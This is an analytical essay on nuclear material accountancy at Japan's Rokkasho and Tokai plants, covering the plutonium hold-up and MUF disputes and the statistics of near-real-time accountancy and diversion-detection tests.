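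Sampling can introduce its own bias. At Karlsruhe, the operator filtered samples before analysis, so the laboratory never measured the plutonium in undissolved fuel particles. The quantities were small, but leaving them out always made the measurement too low. At Rokkasho, instruments estimate the plutonium on the hulls from the neutrons emitted by curium, another element in spent fuel. The method assumes that the ratio of curium to plutonium is the same on the hulls as in the dissolved fuel, but specialists still debate whether it is.

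### Miller's estimate and the goal that grew with the plant

Marvin Miller's 1990 paper, published by the Nuclear Control Institute, a group in Washington, estimated that the smallest loss a yearly balance at Rokkasho could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists reconstructed the estimate in his 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Miller multiplied an uncertainty of 1% of the yearly throughput by the factor of 3.29 to get what the IAEA called the plant's expected accountancy capability. His 246 kg implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that the fuel contained 0.8% plutonium, which gives a throughput of 6,400 kg a year and a smallest detectable loss of 211 kg. A throughput of 8,000 kg gives 263 kg. The estimates differ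 only in how much plutonium they assume in the fuel.

The IAEA had known about the problem for years and allowed for it in its standards. Until the mid-1980s, its criteria for reprocessing plants included an accountancy verification goal, the loss that material accountancy was supposed to detect. The goal was 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of annual throughput, whichever was larger. The percentage made no difference at plants processing up to 30 tonnes of fuel a year, where it came to no more than 8 kg. Among the plants under continuous full safeguards at the time, only Tokai was larger. At Rokkasho the goal would have been about 264 kg, so the plant could have met it and still lost dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium.

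Inspectors were also supposed to investigate any statistically significant MUF, but the data on measurement errors were often incomplete or of poor quality. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, inspectors rarely had firm grounds for challenging an operator's figures.

The IAEA then phased the goal out. Neither the revised safeguards criteria of 1991 nor the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary mentioned it. Some observers saw this as a step towards stricter standards, while Lyman suggested that it hid how little conventional accountancy could do. Either could be right, depending on what replaced the goal, because dropping a target of 264 kg does not by itself enable anyone to detect 8 kg.

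### Whether the detection goals are a test

The safeguards designers do not dispute the arithmetic, but they disagree with the critics about what follows from it. Ehinger, who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Johnson, who had retired from the IAEA, acknowledge that the available measurements were always going to be too insensitive and unreliable to detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial plant by statistics alone.

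Miller argued that the detection goals should serve as performance criteria, so that safeguards at the plant count as effective only if inspectors can detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. He reasoned that the credibility of the international system depends on meeting its own goals, and that strict goals also push national authorities to keep accounts good enough to deter theft by plant staff. Lyman agreed, and added that he had seen no claim in any report on Rokkasho's safeguards that the plant could meet the goals.

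Lyman also proposed tolerating more false alarms, as airports have done since the September 2001 attacks. This would help very little with a yearly balance at Rokkasho. With a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, a threshold low enough to detect an 8 kg loss half the time would produce an alarm in 46% of the years when nothing was missing. To detect it 95% of the time, inspectors would have to accept an alarm in about 94% of those years.

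IAEA officials maintained in the 1990s that large reprocessing plants were safeguardable and that none of the known problems had kept inspectors from attaining their inspection goals. These goals were a list of tasks that the IAEA and the state agree on for each plant: the records to examine, items to count, seals to check and measurements to take. Inspectors can complete that list at a plant whose yearly balance has a 6% chance of revealing an 8 kg loss, so attaining the goals is a weak answer to Miller, who was asking about detection.

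The stronger answer is that the balance is only one part of the safeguards system. The Japanese government has pointed to surveillance and seals, and CNIC has replied that material balances remain the core of IAEA safeguards. Tom Shea of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) made a similar point when he opened the panel discussion recorded in PNNL's *The Evolution of Technical Verification Methods in International Safeguards* (2009), noting that every IAEA safeguards agreement makes accountancy a fundamental measure. But accountancy need not be the only measure, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that judging the system by measurement precision alone underestimates it. The Office also found the contribution of the other measures very difficult to quantify. In its view, if the IAEA could not show that these measures detect diversion with high confidence, the agency would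 have to admit that it could not hold a large plant to the same standard as a small one.

Suppose seals, cameras, checks of the design and more frequent balances together detect a diversion of 8 kg with probability p, independently of the yearly balance. The diversion then goes undetected with probability 0.94 × (1 − p). To keep this at or below 5%, p must be at least about 95%, so almost all of the detection has to come from these other measures.

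### What the other measures add

The gains are clearest at the two ends of the plant, where the plutonium is in items that can be counted. At the front end, twelve cameras cover the storage ponds from above and six cover the unloading bays under water, while neutron and gamma detectors in the unloading canals show whether spent fuel is passing and in which direction. At the other end, canisters of powder go into a guarded store. Inspectors can compare the numbers of assemblies and canisters with the records exactly, and they don't have to measure the same items again if surveillance has remained intact.

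In between, the plutonium is in solution, and a diverter would need to draw some off through a pipe. To get eight kilograms of plutonium, he would have to remove about 4,000 litres of solution from the dissolver, 800 litres from the last extraction cycle, or 30 to 40 litres of concentrated liquor from the evaporator. The evaporator liquor would fit in two jerrycans, but taking the dissolver solution would require shielded equipment and somewhere to store the intensely radioactive acid.

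Shielding walls and cameras make a removal harder, but pipes have to pass through the walls. A large reprocessing plant has more than 1,000 such openings, including buried lines to neighbouring buildings. Inspectors at Rokkasho therefore checked the plant against its drawings during construction. They traced critical pipes, rechecked randomly chosen parts of the cells just before builders closed them, and recorded the layout in three dimensions with a laser rangefinder so they could look for later changes. They couldn't check everything, so they set priorities, verifying some features completely and others only by a small random sample. They also sometimes lost track of what had happened to a part after they had checked it. IAEA experts concede that such checks can never entirely exclude a hidden pipe. Nobody can express the remaining doubt as a probability, as one can for a sample of sealed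 cans, because the number of possible hidden routes is unknown.

Many instruments at Rokkasho belong to the operator or serve several parties, so the IAEA has to authenticate their data. It uses sealed enclosures, encryption and comparisons between adjoining tanks as evidence that nobody has altered the readings. An automatic system also tracks the inspectors' sample vials from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back, and confirms that each sample came from the right tank. These measures make false entries harder to conceal, but they do not reduce sigma-MUF, because an authenticated reading still contains its ordinary measurement error.

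The gain in speed is easier to measure. Preparing samples, sending them to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and evaluating the results could take up to three months, while the detection goal for separated plutonium is one month. Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese authorities, and inspectors verify the material in process about every ten days. They chose this interval partly because the sampling system cannot draw from enough tanks at once for a single monthly check. Frequent balances, known as near-real-time accountancy, also reduce the amount of plutonium each one covers.

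Lyman also objected to the system's reliance on cooperation. Members of the team that developed the safeguards had named open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important factor in the safeguards' success. He argued that a system that relies on cooperation is likely to fail with an uncooperative state, the case for which safeguards matter most. Ehinger and Johnson partly support his view, recommending that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever possible.

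### The cost

The cost is hard to total because the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator shared it, and other states contributed equipment and experts, but the scale of the effort gives some idea. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems at the plant. The IAEA's project team had about 35 members in its final stage. The operator built scale models of an extraction system and an evaporator to learn how to estimate the plutonium inside them.

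Inspectors are the other large expense. The standard safeguards agreement caps routine inspection of such a plant, in person-days a year, at 30 times the square root of its annual plutonium throughput in kilograms. The cap is 2,400 person-days for 6,400 kg and about 2,680 for 8,000 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment equated the first figure with two inspectors on duty around the clock plus 210 days of extra visits, or ten full-time posts. Elsewhere the Office estimated that Rokkasho would need roughly 45 inspectors, when the IAEA had only about 200 inspectors and assistants worldwide. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the larger one includes work away from the plant. By either estimate, one plant takes up a noticeable share of the agency's inspection staff.

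Cost also limits improvements to inspections elsewhere. NPPP (2016), a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas, gave three reasons why improvements that experts had discussed for decades remained unused: cost, industry opposition to intrusive inspections, and states' concerns about sovereignty.

Some attempts to save money at Rokkasho increased spending. Between 1988 and 1992, a forum of more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA drew up recommendations for large reprocessing plants. It advised the agency to consider using the operator's instruments where space and funds were short. Most of the systems were then installed with few or no protections against tampering. Adding these protections later raised the cost considerably, and Ehinger and Johnson think that equipment owned and controlled by the IAEA might have been cheaper.

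## Plutonium left in the equipment at Tokai

Rokkasho's yearly balance so far exists only as a calculation. At Tokai, a coastal village about 100 km north of Tokyo, operators have handled plutonium for decades, and the IAEA has had to deal with large amounts of it that nobody could measure well. The most public dispute concerned the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium oxide powders. The government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) built it to supply two fast reactors, the experimental Joyo and the prototype Monju.

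### Powder in the gloveboxes

*An Introduction of Automated MOX Facility, PFPF* (Nakano, Ohtani and colleagues, 1989) reports that PNC started building the PFPF in 1982 and finished installing the equipment in 1987. Automatic machines processed the powder inside gloveboxes, sealed chambers with transparent panels and built-in gloves. *Material Accountancy System at a New Automated Mixed-Oxide Facility*, a 1987 conference paper, describes an automatic accounting system that derived its data in real time from the amounts of material transferred. Powder that settles inside a machine is not transferred out, so such a system can reveal it only indirectly, when less material leaves a glovebox than went in.

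The plant started up in October 1988, and engineers and IAEA inspectors soon noticed powder building up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* (May 1994). An inspection in 1990 found about 20 kg of plutonium stuck in the equipment. Staff cleaned the gloveboxes twice a year, but the amount kept growing.

The designers had expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stay in each of the 17 gloveboxes, or roughly 26 kg in all. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that three of the boxes held 43 kg between them by the spring of 1994. That was nearly ten times the expected amount. The Christian Science Monitor put the other 14 at just over 29 kg, or about 2 kg each, which was not far above the design figure.

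Sources differ on the total. Lyman's paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center gives a MUF of about 69 kg, other accounts from 1994 give 70 kg, and the figures for the individual boxes add up to about 73 kg. These differences are small compared with the error in measuring the powder.

### The neutron counters

PNC could have emptied the equipment before every inventory, but its staff wanted to avoid that. Takahashi, Seya and Hirata (1990) wrote in *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF* that a complete clean-out was difficult in practice because the machines were hard to overhaul, and that without a way to measure hold-up in place, cleaning for inspections would greatly disturb production. They investigated using a hand-held neutron detector to make that measurement.

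PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States jointly developed the larger instrument. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes two polyethylene slabs containing neutron detectors, which staff place on either side of a glovebox. Some plutonium isotopes fission spontaneously and release several neutrons almost at once. The electronics pick out neutrons that arrive close together, which distinguishes fission from sources that emit neutrons one at a time. A portable lifter moves the slabs along the glovebox until they have covered all of it, and a calibration converts the count into grams of plutonium.

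That conversion is the weak step because the share of neutrons reaching the detectors depends on where the powder lies and how much machinery is between it and the detectors, and nobody can see all of the powder. Lyman put the system's overall uncertainty at about 15% and attributed it partly to measurement biases. Nuclear Monitor gave an official figure of 10% and noted that some engineers thought it could be as high as 15%. The Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun reported 5 to 10%.

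### What 15% of 69 kg means

If 15% is one standard deviation, the error on 69 kg is about 10.4 kg. Inspectors comparing the powder missing from the accounts with the powder found by the counters would have detected a loss of 8 kg with a probability of

Φ(8/10.4 − 1.645) ≈ 19%.

Nearly all the missing plutonium could therefore have been in the gloveboxes, as everyone at the plant believed, while a significant quantity was somewhere else. If the error were 10%, the detection probability would rise to 31%, and if it were 5%, to 75%. If the 15% is a range of two standard deviations, the probability is about 46%. None of these probabilities reaches 95%.

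The problem grew with the amount of powder. The table keeps the error at 15% and ignores every other source of error:

| Plutonium in the equipment | Standard deviation | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 kg (inspection of 1990) | 3.0 kg | 85% |
| 25.5 kg (designers' expectation) | 3.8 kg | 67% |
| 69 kg (1994) | 10.4 kg | 19% |
| 10 kg (upper limit after the clean-out) | 1.5 kg | over 99% |

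With this instrument, inspectors could reach a 95% detection probability only while the equipment held no more than about 16 kg. Even the amount the designers had planned for exceeded that limit. With 69 kg in the equipment, the instrument's error would have had to be no more than 3.5%.

The Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's estimate for Rokkasho, put the hold-up at about 10% of the plant's annual throughput, which implies that the plant handled roughly 700 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects ordinary measurement errors of 0.5% in plutonium fabrication, which would come to about 3.5 kg in the plant's yearly balance, a third of the error in the hold-up.

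These calculations cover the plant's history since 1988. A balance for a single year includes only that year's change in hold-up, and if the counters are always off by the same percentage, much of the error cancels between the opening and closing inventories. If hold-up grew from 50 to 69 kg, for example, it would add an error of only 2.9 kg to that year's balance. But the errors would accumulate from year to year, so a diverter could take a little each year and stay within the growing uncertainty.

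### Why a sample would not have helped

Powder in a glovebox doesn't come in separate units that an operator can list and an inspector can sample, as cans in a store do. It lies in cracks, corners and pores, and the amount scraped from one surface is a poor guide to the amount on the next. The powder also built up unevenly across the 17 boxes. Three were heavily loaded, and an inspector who sampled three boxes at random would have missed all of the heavily loaded ones more than half the time.

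Chemical analysis can't replace the missing list. A laboratory can measure the proportion of plutonium in a powder sample very accurately, but inspectors also need to know how much powder is in the machine, and they can weigh it only after someone removes it.

The counters covered every box, so there was no sampling error to reduce. The chance of detecting a loss depended on whether the boxes shared the same measurement error. If each box had an independent error of 15%, the errors would have partly cancelled, leaving a standard deviation of about 3.9 kg for the whole line and a 66% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. With a single calibration bias affecting every box, the chance falls back to 19%. The biases that Lyman mentions suggest that at least part of the error was shared.

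### Disclosure

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyse it chemically, but according to Lyman, PNC balked. A letter from the Nuclear Control Institute to the US Secretary of State, dated 4 May 1994, also states that the IAEA had told Japan a clean-out inventory was necessary because the hold-up exceeded the agency's limits. The letter is quoted in a North Korean complaint, which the IAEA circulated in its *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994). The evidence for the IAEA's demand comes from critics of the plant, though later events fit their account.

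On 9 May the institute released the letter, which called for the plant to shut until staff had cleaned out the plutonium and determined how much there was. Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its plutonium at the time, which made the timing awkward. A Foreign Ministry spokesman replied the next day that the plutonium was "not 'missing' at all". Yukiya Amano, then a ministry official and later the IAEA's Director General, told The Christian Science Monitor that Japan had told the IAEA all the facts and hidden nothing. Officials conceded that they had not volunteered the information to the public.

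Nuclear Monitor reported that they had also left the discrepancy out of their records of the plant's total plutonium until the institute raised it. North Korea called the plutonium "undeclared" and claimed that the IAEA had not known about it. The 1990 paper on the counters contradicts that claim. One of its authors worked for the IAEA, so the agency knew about the hold-up four years before the newspapers did, though it may not have known the exact amount.

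According to a British minister's summary in Hansard (1994), the IAEA stated in a press release on 25 May that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing or unaccounted for. Critics continued to call it unaccounted for. The disagreement comes partly from how the powder is recorded. If the operator leaves it out of the closing inventory, MUF is 69 kg. If he adds the counters' estimate, MUF drops to around zero, but the error in that estimate increases sigma-MUF. The second method is sound accounting, and it leaves the chance of detecting a missing 8 kg at 19%.

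Hardly anyone involved suspected diversion. Jinzaburo Takagi, the physicist who led CNIC and one of the plant's harshest critics, doubted that any plutonium had left the building, but he worried that other countries might conclude otherwise if the IAEA couldn't establish where it was. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes the inspectors' dilemma in such cases: if they report a possible diversion, it may well be a false alarm, but if they wait until they are sure, they may miss their own deadline. The deadline for separated plutonium was one month, and by May 1994 the powder had been accumulating for more than five years.

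### The clean-out

PNC then agreed to stop the plant, recover the powder and install new gloveboxes designed to trap less of it. In November 1996 it announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg. Lyman puts the cost at $100 million.

*Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility* (Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita, 2002), a paper by the operator's engineers, confirms that the plant had replaced eight gloveboxes since 1996 and added a system to recover stray powder. It gives neither the cost nor the remaining MUF. If the $100 million was spent only on replacing these gloveboxes, each replacement cost $12.5 million. A Japanese official told reporters in 1994 that replacing one box cost tens of millions of dollars, so the total may have been higher.

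Workers first scraped out what powder they could reach through the gloves. This left up to about 1 kg of powder in a box, lodged among machinery that filled almost all of the space. They then detached the box, which weighed up to six tonnes, from the line and moved it to a special chamber in the basement, where workers in air-supplied suits cut it up with plasma torches, helped by a robot arm and manipulators. Each box took 50 to 100 working days, depending mainly on how much powder remained, and produced about 170 drums of radioactive waste. The work continued until 2000, long after PNC had announced the lower MUF. That timing makes sense if the first cleaning removed most of the plutonium and the dismantling recovered the rest.

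Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues (2011), in *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards*, argue that designers should discuss safeguards with the IAEA at the planning stage to avoid expensive retrofits like this one. This might have helped at Tokai, because the powder would have been easier to recover from machines that left room for cleaning. But it might not have prevented the build-up. A Japanese official said in 1994 that nobody could have predicted the amount, because there was too little experience with such a plant.

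Outsiders have also found it hard to check the accounts since then. In its figures for 2004, Japan attributed a 9 kg decrease in plutonium at its fuel fabrication facility to "internal processes", a category that included transfers to waste. CNIC complained that the figure meant little, because it could combine MUF with losses whose causes were known.

### The scrap store

Tokai also had a store of fuel scrap from decades of MOX research and production. Press reports in the mid-1990s put its contents at 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. The scrap was in containers, so inspectors could count them and draw samples, but the material inside was hard to measure.

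Los Alamos had developed a neutron counter for plutonium scrap that worked well on clean material, but much of the Tokai scrap was damp or contaminated with substances containing light elements. Alpha particles from plutonium knock extra neutrons out of light elements, which interfere with measuring the fission neutrons. According to Lyman, the error for heavily contaminated scrap was between 10 and 50%, compared with the 4% the IAEA expects.

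He worked through the most favourable case. An error of 10% on 150 kg is 15 kg, so the smallest loss that would be detected with 95% probability is about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. If the error were 50% for the whole store, losing all 150 kg would trigger an alarm only 64% of the time. Even if the 4% standard were met, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 20 kg.

Lyman's calculation assumes that every container shares the same error. If the errors varied independently between containers, sampling would help a great deal. Three hundred containers holding 0.5 kg each, with an independent error of 10% per container, would have a combined error of less than 1 kg. The errors were probably partly shared, because contamination differs between containers but can push many readings in the same direction. Inspectors had no easy way to find out how much was shared, because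 the usual check on a neutron counter is to analyse a few grams from the same can, and scrap is too lumpy for such a small sample to represent the rest.

The IAEA therefore asked PNC to purify the scrap chemically, which would turn it into a uniform material that a laboratory could sample. PNC had long-range plans for a plant to do this, but only in 1998 did it formally agree with the agency on a five-year programme to homogenise the scrap gradually. In 2000 the IAEA mentioned new surveillance arrangements for receiving and storing MOX scrap in Japan. When Lyman looked for the programme's results in 2005, he found no public information about them, so it is unclear whether the problem was resolved.

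### The missing 206 kg at the reprocessing plant

In January 2003 Japan disclosed another kind of discrepancy at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977. The plant had a cumulative shipper/receiver difference of 206 kg. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium, so the shortfall was just under 3% of what the power stations were supposed to have sent. Averaged over 25 years, the shortfall was about one significant quantity a year.

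As is usual for spent fuel, the power stations' figures came from reactor models, and the first real measurement took place at Tokai's input tank. An error in the models would look the same as a loss on the way there. A few months after the disclosure, Japan divided up the total:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
| --- | --- |
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
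| Stuck to the cladding hulls | 12 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |

The amount on the hulls is the smallest, an estimated 12 kg. The estimate came from direct measurement with a neutron monitor that the operator and Los Alamos had developed for hulls.

Some of the plutonium certainly decayed, because plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years. The amount depends on the fuel's composition and how long it waited. If plutonium-241 made up 12% of the plutonium, an illustrative figure, a loss of 29 kg would imply an average wait of eight or nine months, and a two-year wait would give a loss of about 79 kg. The operator could calculate the decay accurately from the date of each delivery, if the power stations had the initial composition right.

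Most of the explanation therefore depends on the 106 kg in the liquid waste. Undissolved residue had collected on filters, and when staff washed the filters, the residue went to the waste tanks without passing through the input tank. The mechanism is plausible, but the figure is hard to verify. The IAEA acknowledged that the amounts sent to waste storage had not been adequately measured in the past (UN News, *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, 2003). The IAEA expects 25% uncertainty for waste, which on 106 kg would be about 27 kg, more than three significant quantities. Lyman asked how Japan could have derived such precise figures from such poor measurements, and the published breakdown does not explain this.

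Even so, diversion is an unlikely explanation. Someone would have had to remove the plutonium before it reached the input tank, while it was still in intensely radioactive fuel or solution. At the concentration planned for Rokkasho's dissolver, taking 206 kg would mean removing about 100,000 litres of solution. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the plant.

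The last 59 kg is about 0.8% of the plutonium that the power stations had calculated, and errors in their reactor models could easily account for it. No one can now test this directly because the fuel was dissolved years ago, whereas PNC could eventually check its gloveboxes because the powder was still inside.

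## Near-real-time accountancy: balances closed every week

At Tokai, plutonium powder built up in the gloveboxes for more than five years before the operator agreed to recover and measure it. Closing the material balance more often shortens such delays and reduces the amount of plutonium each balance covers. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium evenly over 40 working weeks, a 1% error is 2 kg in a weekly balance, compared with 80 kg in a single balance for the whole period.

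In near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), the operator closes a balance every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running, and inspectors test the series of results for losses. The method works well against a diverter who takes 8 kg at once, if the operator can accurately measure the plutonium inside the plant. But it may do no better than a single year-end balance against a diverter who takes 200 g a week for 40 weeks.

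### Taking inventory while the plant runs

For a yearly inventory, the operator can stop the process and wash most of the plutonium into tanks that are easy to measure. For NRTA, the operator has to measure the plutonium wherever it is while the plant is running. Between 1980 and 1982, experts from Japan, the United States, West Germany, Euratom and the IAEA worked out how to do this for a hypothetical plant processing 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel and 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Gupta's *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (1983) put the plutonium inside the running plant at about 555 kg. About 25 buffer tanks held 95% of it, and the remaining 30 kg was in extraction columns, an evaporator and other equipment.

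The operator would measure the solution in these tanks the same way as in Rokkasho's input tank, using its volume and a laboratory sample. The workshop wanted each measurement finished within the 8 to 24 hours that solution typically stays in a tank, so that inspectors could still check the same liquid.

Columns are harder to measure. Two liquids that don't mix flow past each other, and plutonium passes from one to the other, so its concentration changes along the whole height of the column. Engineers therefore estimate the contents from the flows and concentrations at the inlets and outlets. One of the workshop's models assumes that the concentration changes exponentially along the column. Another divides the column into ideal stages and adds up their contents, and a third starts from a known steady state and corrects for small departures from it.

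The workshop treated the 30 kg outside the tanks as constant in its main calculations, so it canceled out of each balance. If that amount varies by 10%, it can raise or lower a balance by up to 3 kg.

Plants that close balances daily also estimate part of the inventory instead of measuring it. Even the best systems do this, according to *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015), because few plants equip every unit with an instrument that measures the material inside it.

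### How errors carry over from week to week

The closing inventory of one week is the opening inventory of the next. If the operator overestimates it by 3 kg, the MUF for the week just ended is 3 kg too low and the MUF for the following week is 3 kg too high. Inventory errors therefore push neighbouring balances in opposite directions. A systematic error in the transfers, such as an input tank that reads 0.5% low every week, pushes all the balances the same way.

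Seifert (1990), in *Application of Near Real Time Accountancy to Nuclear Material Balance Data*, collects these links in a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each balance. The diagonal holds the variance of each MUF, and the other entries show how strongly the errors of two balances move together. Let σT be the error in one week's transfers and σI the error in one inventory. If all errors are random, the entries are:

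- variance of one week's MUF: σT² + 2σI²
- covariance of neighbouring weeks: −σI²
- covariance of weeks further apart: 0

In the example with 200 kg a week, σT is 2 kg, and the workshop used about 2.1 kg for σI. One week's MUF then has a standard deviation of 3.6 kg, and the MUFs of neighbouring weeks have a correlation of −0.34. After a MUF of +5 kg, analysts should expect about −1.7 kg the following week, so a MUF of zero would be about 1.7 kg higher than expected.

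The difference between the observed MUF and the MUF expected from all earlier balances is called the MUF residual. Analysts calculate it for each balance and divide it by its standard deviation. If nothing is missing, the result is a series of independent numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

### Page's test and two alternatives

Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page devised for industrial quality control, keeps a running score S of these standardised residuals:

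1. Start with S = 0.
2. After each balance, add the new residual x to S and subtract a fixed allowance k.
3. If the result is negative, set S back to zero.
4. If S exceeds a threshold h, raise an alarm. Otherwise, wait for the next balance.

The formula is S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k). Burr and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual value of k. With that value, h must be about 4.8 for 40 balances and a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole year.

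In the following invented run, one standard deviation is 2 kg, and somebody takes 3 kg a week from week 4 onwards:

| Week | Residual x | Old S + x − 0.5 | New S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 6.3: alarm |

No single week would trigger an alarm, because testing each of the 40 balances separately would require a residual above about 3. The score exceeds the threshold in week 8, when 15 kg is already missing. Resetting S to zero stops a run of low results early in the year from masking a loss that begins later.

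The allowance, k, determines which losses the test detects best. The test is most sensitive to a steady loss of 2k standard deviations per balance, which is 2 kg a week in this example. A loss of 0.2 kg a week adds only 0.1 to each residual, while the allowance subtracts 0.5, so the score rarely builds up.

The cumulative-MUF test, or CUMUF, adds up all the MUFs since the start of the year. After each balance, analysts compare the total with a threshold for that point in the year. CUMUF is suited to detecting a loss that begins with the first balance and continues at the same rate.

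Researchers at Karlsruhe developed a third test, GEMUF. Statistical theory gives a single best test for any known pattern of removals over time. Inspectors don't know the diverter's pattern, so GEMUF estimates it from the observed MUFs. It combines the MUFs, allowing for their correlations, into one number that measures how unusual the whole series is. GEMUF therefore responds to any odd pattern, including unexplained gains, but it is less likely to detect a diversion than a test designed for the pattern that actually occurs. Applied once at the end of the 40 weeks, with purely random errors of 2 kg a week, it would detect an 8 kg loss in a single week about 48% of the time.

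The thresholds for these tests have no simple formula, so analysts simulate thousands of loss-free years and count the alarms. Seifert calculated how many simulations they need. The probability that the estimated alarm rate is off by more than one percentage point is up to 53% with 1,000 simulated years and below 5% with 10,000.

### An 8 kg loss in a 40-week year

Suppose first that the operator knows the inventory inside the plant exactly and that the 1% error in each week's transfers is purely random. A loss of 8 kg in one week is then four standard deviations. To keep the false-alarm rate for the year at 5%, each of the 40 weekly tests can have a rate of only about 0.13%. The threshold is 3.02 standard deviations, or about 6 kg, and the detection probability is

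Φ(4 − 3.02) ≈ 84%.

With the same measurements but only one balance at the end of the year, the error would be 2 kg × √40, or 12.6 kg, and the detection probability would be 16%.

If the diverter instead took the same 8 kg in weekly portions of 0.2 kg, each a tenth of a standard deviation, the weekly tests would raise an alarm in about 7% of years, compared with 5% of years without any loss. Adding up all 40 balances raises the detection probability to 16%, the same as for the single yearly balance. If the 1% error is purely systematic, the errors add up to 80 kg and the probability falls to 6%, as in the yearly balance at Rokkasho.

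Systematic error interferes much less with detecting a sudden loss, because analysts can estimate the bias from the other weeks. Suppose half the variance is random and half systematic, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 kg. By week 20, the analysts can use 19 earlier balances to estimate the bias, then subtract it. An 8 kg loss that week is then about 5.5 standard deviations, and they would detect it 99% of the time. If the same 8 kg were lost steadily over the year, they would detect it only 7% of the time, because a steady loss looks like a bias and they would subtract most of it too.

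### What inventory error does

The 84% depends on knowing exactly how much plutonium is in the plant each week. The table adds a random error in each inventory and keeps the transfer errors random:

| Error in each inventory | Standard deviation of a weekly MUF | 8 kg in one week, tested that week | 8 kg spread over the year, one test of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 kg | 84% | 16% |
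| 1 kg | 2.4 kg | 60% | 15% |
| 2.1 kg | 3.6 kg | 22% | 15% |
| 5 kg | 7.3 kg | 3% | 14% |

With the workshop's inventory error of 2.1 kg, most of the advantage disappears. Testing residuals instead of raw MUFs raises the 22% to about 27%. Waiting for the next few balances raises it to about 35%, because an inventory error in one balance reverses in the next but a real loss does not.

Detection of the spread loss hardly changes, because the inventories between the first and the last cancel in the yearly total. With an error of 5 kg per inventory, the yearly total would detect the sudden loss 14% of the time, while weekly tests would raise an alarm in only about 8% of such years, including false alarms. Closing balances more often than the inventory measurements justify can therefore make detection worse.

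Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985) point out in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method* that the systematic part of the inventory error cancels out of each balance when the operator measures similar amounts in the same way every time. The random part remains, and it grows with the amount of plutonium in the process.

### The objection of Avenhaus and Jaech

In 1981 Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech, two specialists in safeguards statistics, objected that dividing a year into more balances does not necessarily improve detection of a protracted loss. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012) paraphrase this objection in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*.

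In the game-theoretic model, the diverter divides a total loss M among the weekly balances and the inspector chooses a test. If the inspector knew the division, the best test would weight the balances by Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is their covariance matrix and m is the list of losses. The diverter can make all these weights equal by setting each week's loss in proportion to the covariance between that week's MUF and the total MUF for the year. The inspector's best test is then the plain sum of all the balances, which is the yearly balance.

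No test can therefore guarantee a detection probability above

Φ(M/σ − 1.645),

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly total. The inspector can always achieve this value by testing the total, because the total contains the whole loss however the diverter divides it. In the 40-week example with an inventory error of 2.1 kg, the diverter's best plan is to take about 0.4 kg in the first and last weeks and 0.19 kg in each of the others. The detection probability is 15%. The limit applies to every test that uses only these balances, including one that a machine-learning system derives from past data.

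It depends on several conditions. The errors must be roughly normal with a known covariance matrix, and the whole loss must fall between the year's opening and closing inventories. The diverter must be free to spread the loss as he likes. Inspectors must care only whether they detect the loss by the end of the year, not how soon. The extra balances must not come with better measurements of the transfers. If the operator takes more measurements to close more balances, the random errors shrink and detection can improve, as Burr and colleagues note in their 2012 slides. Because this gain comes from the measurements, inspectors would get it with a yearly test too.

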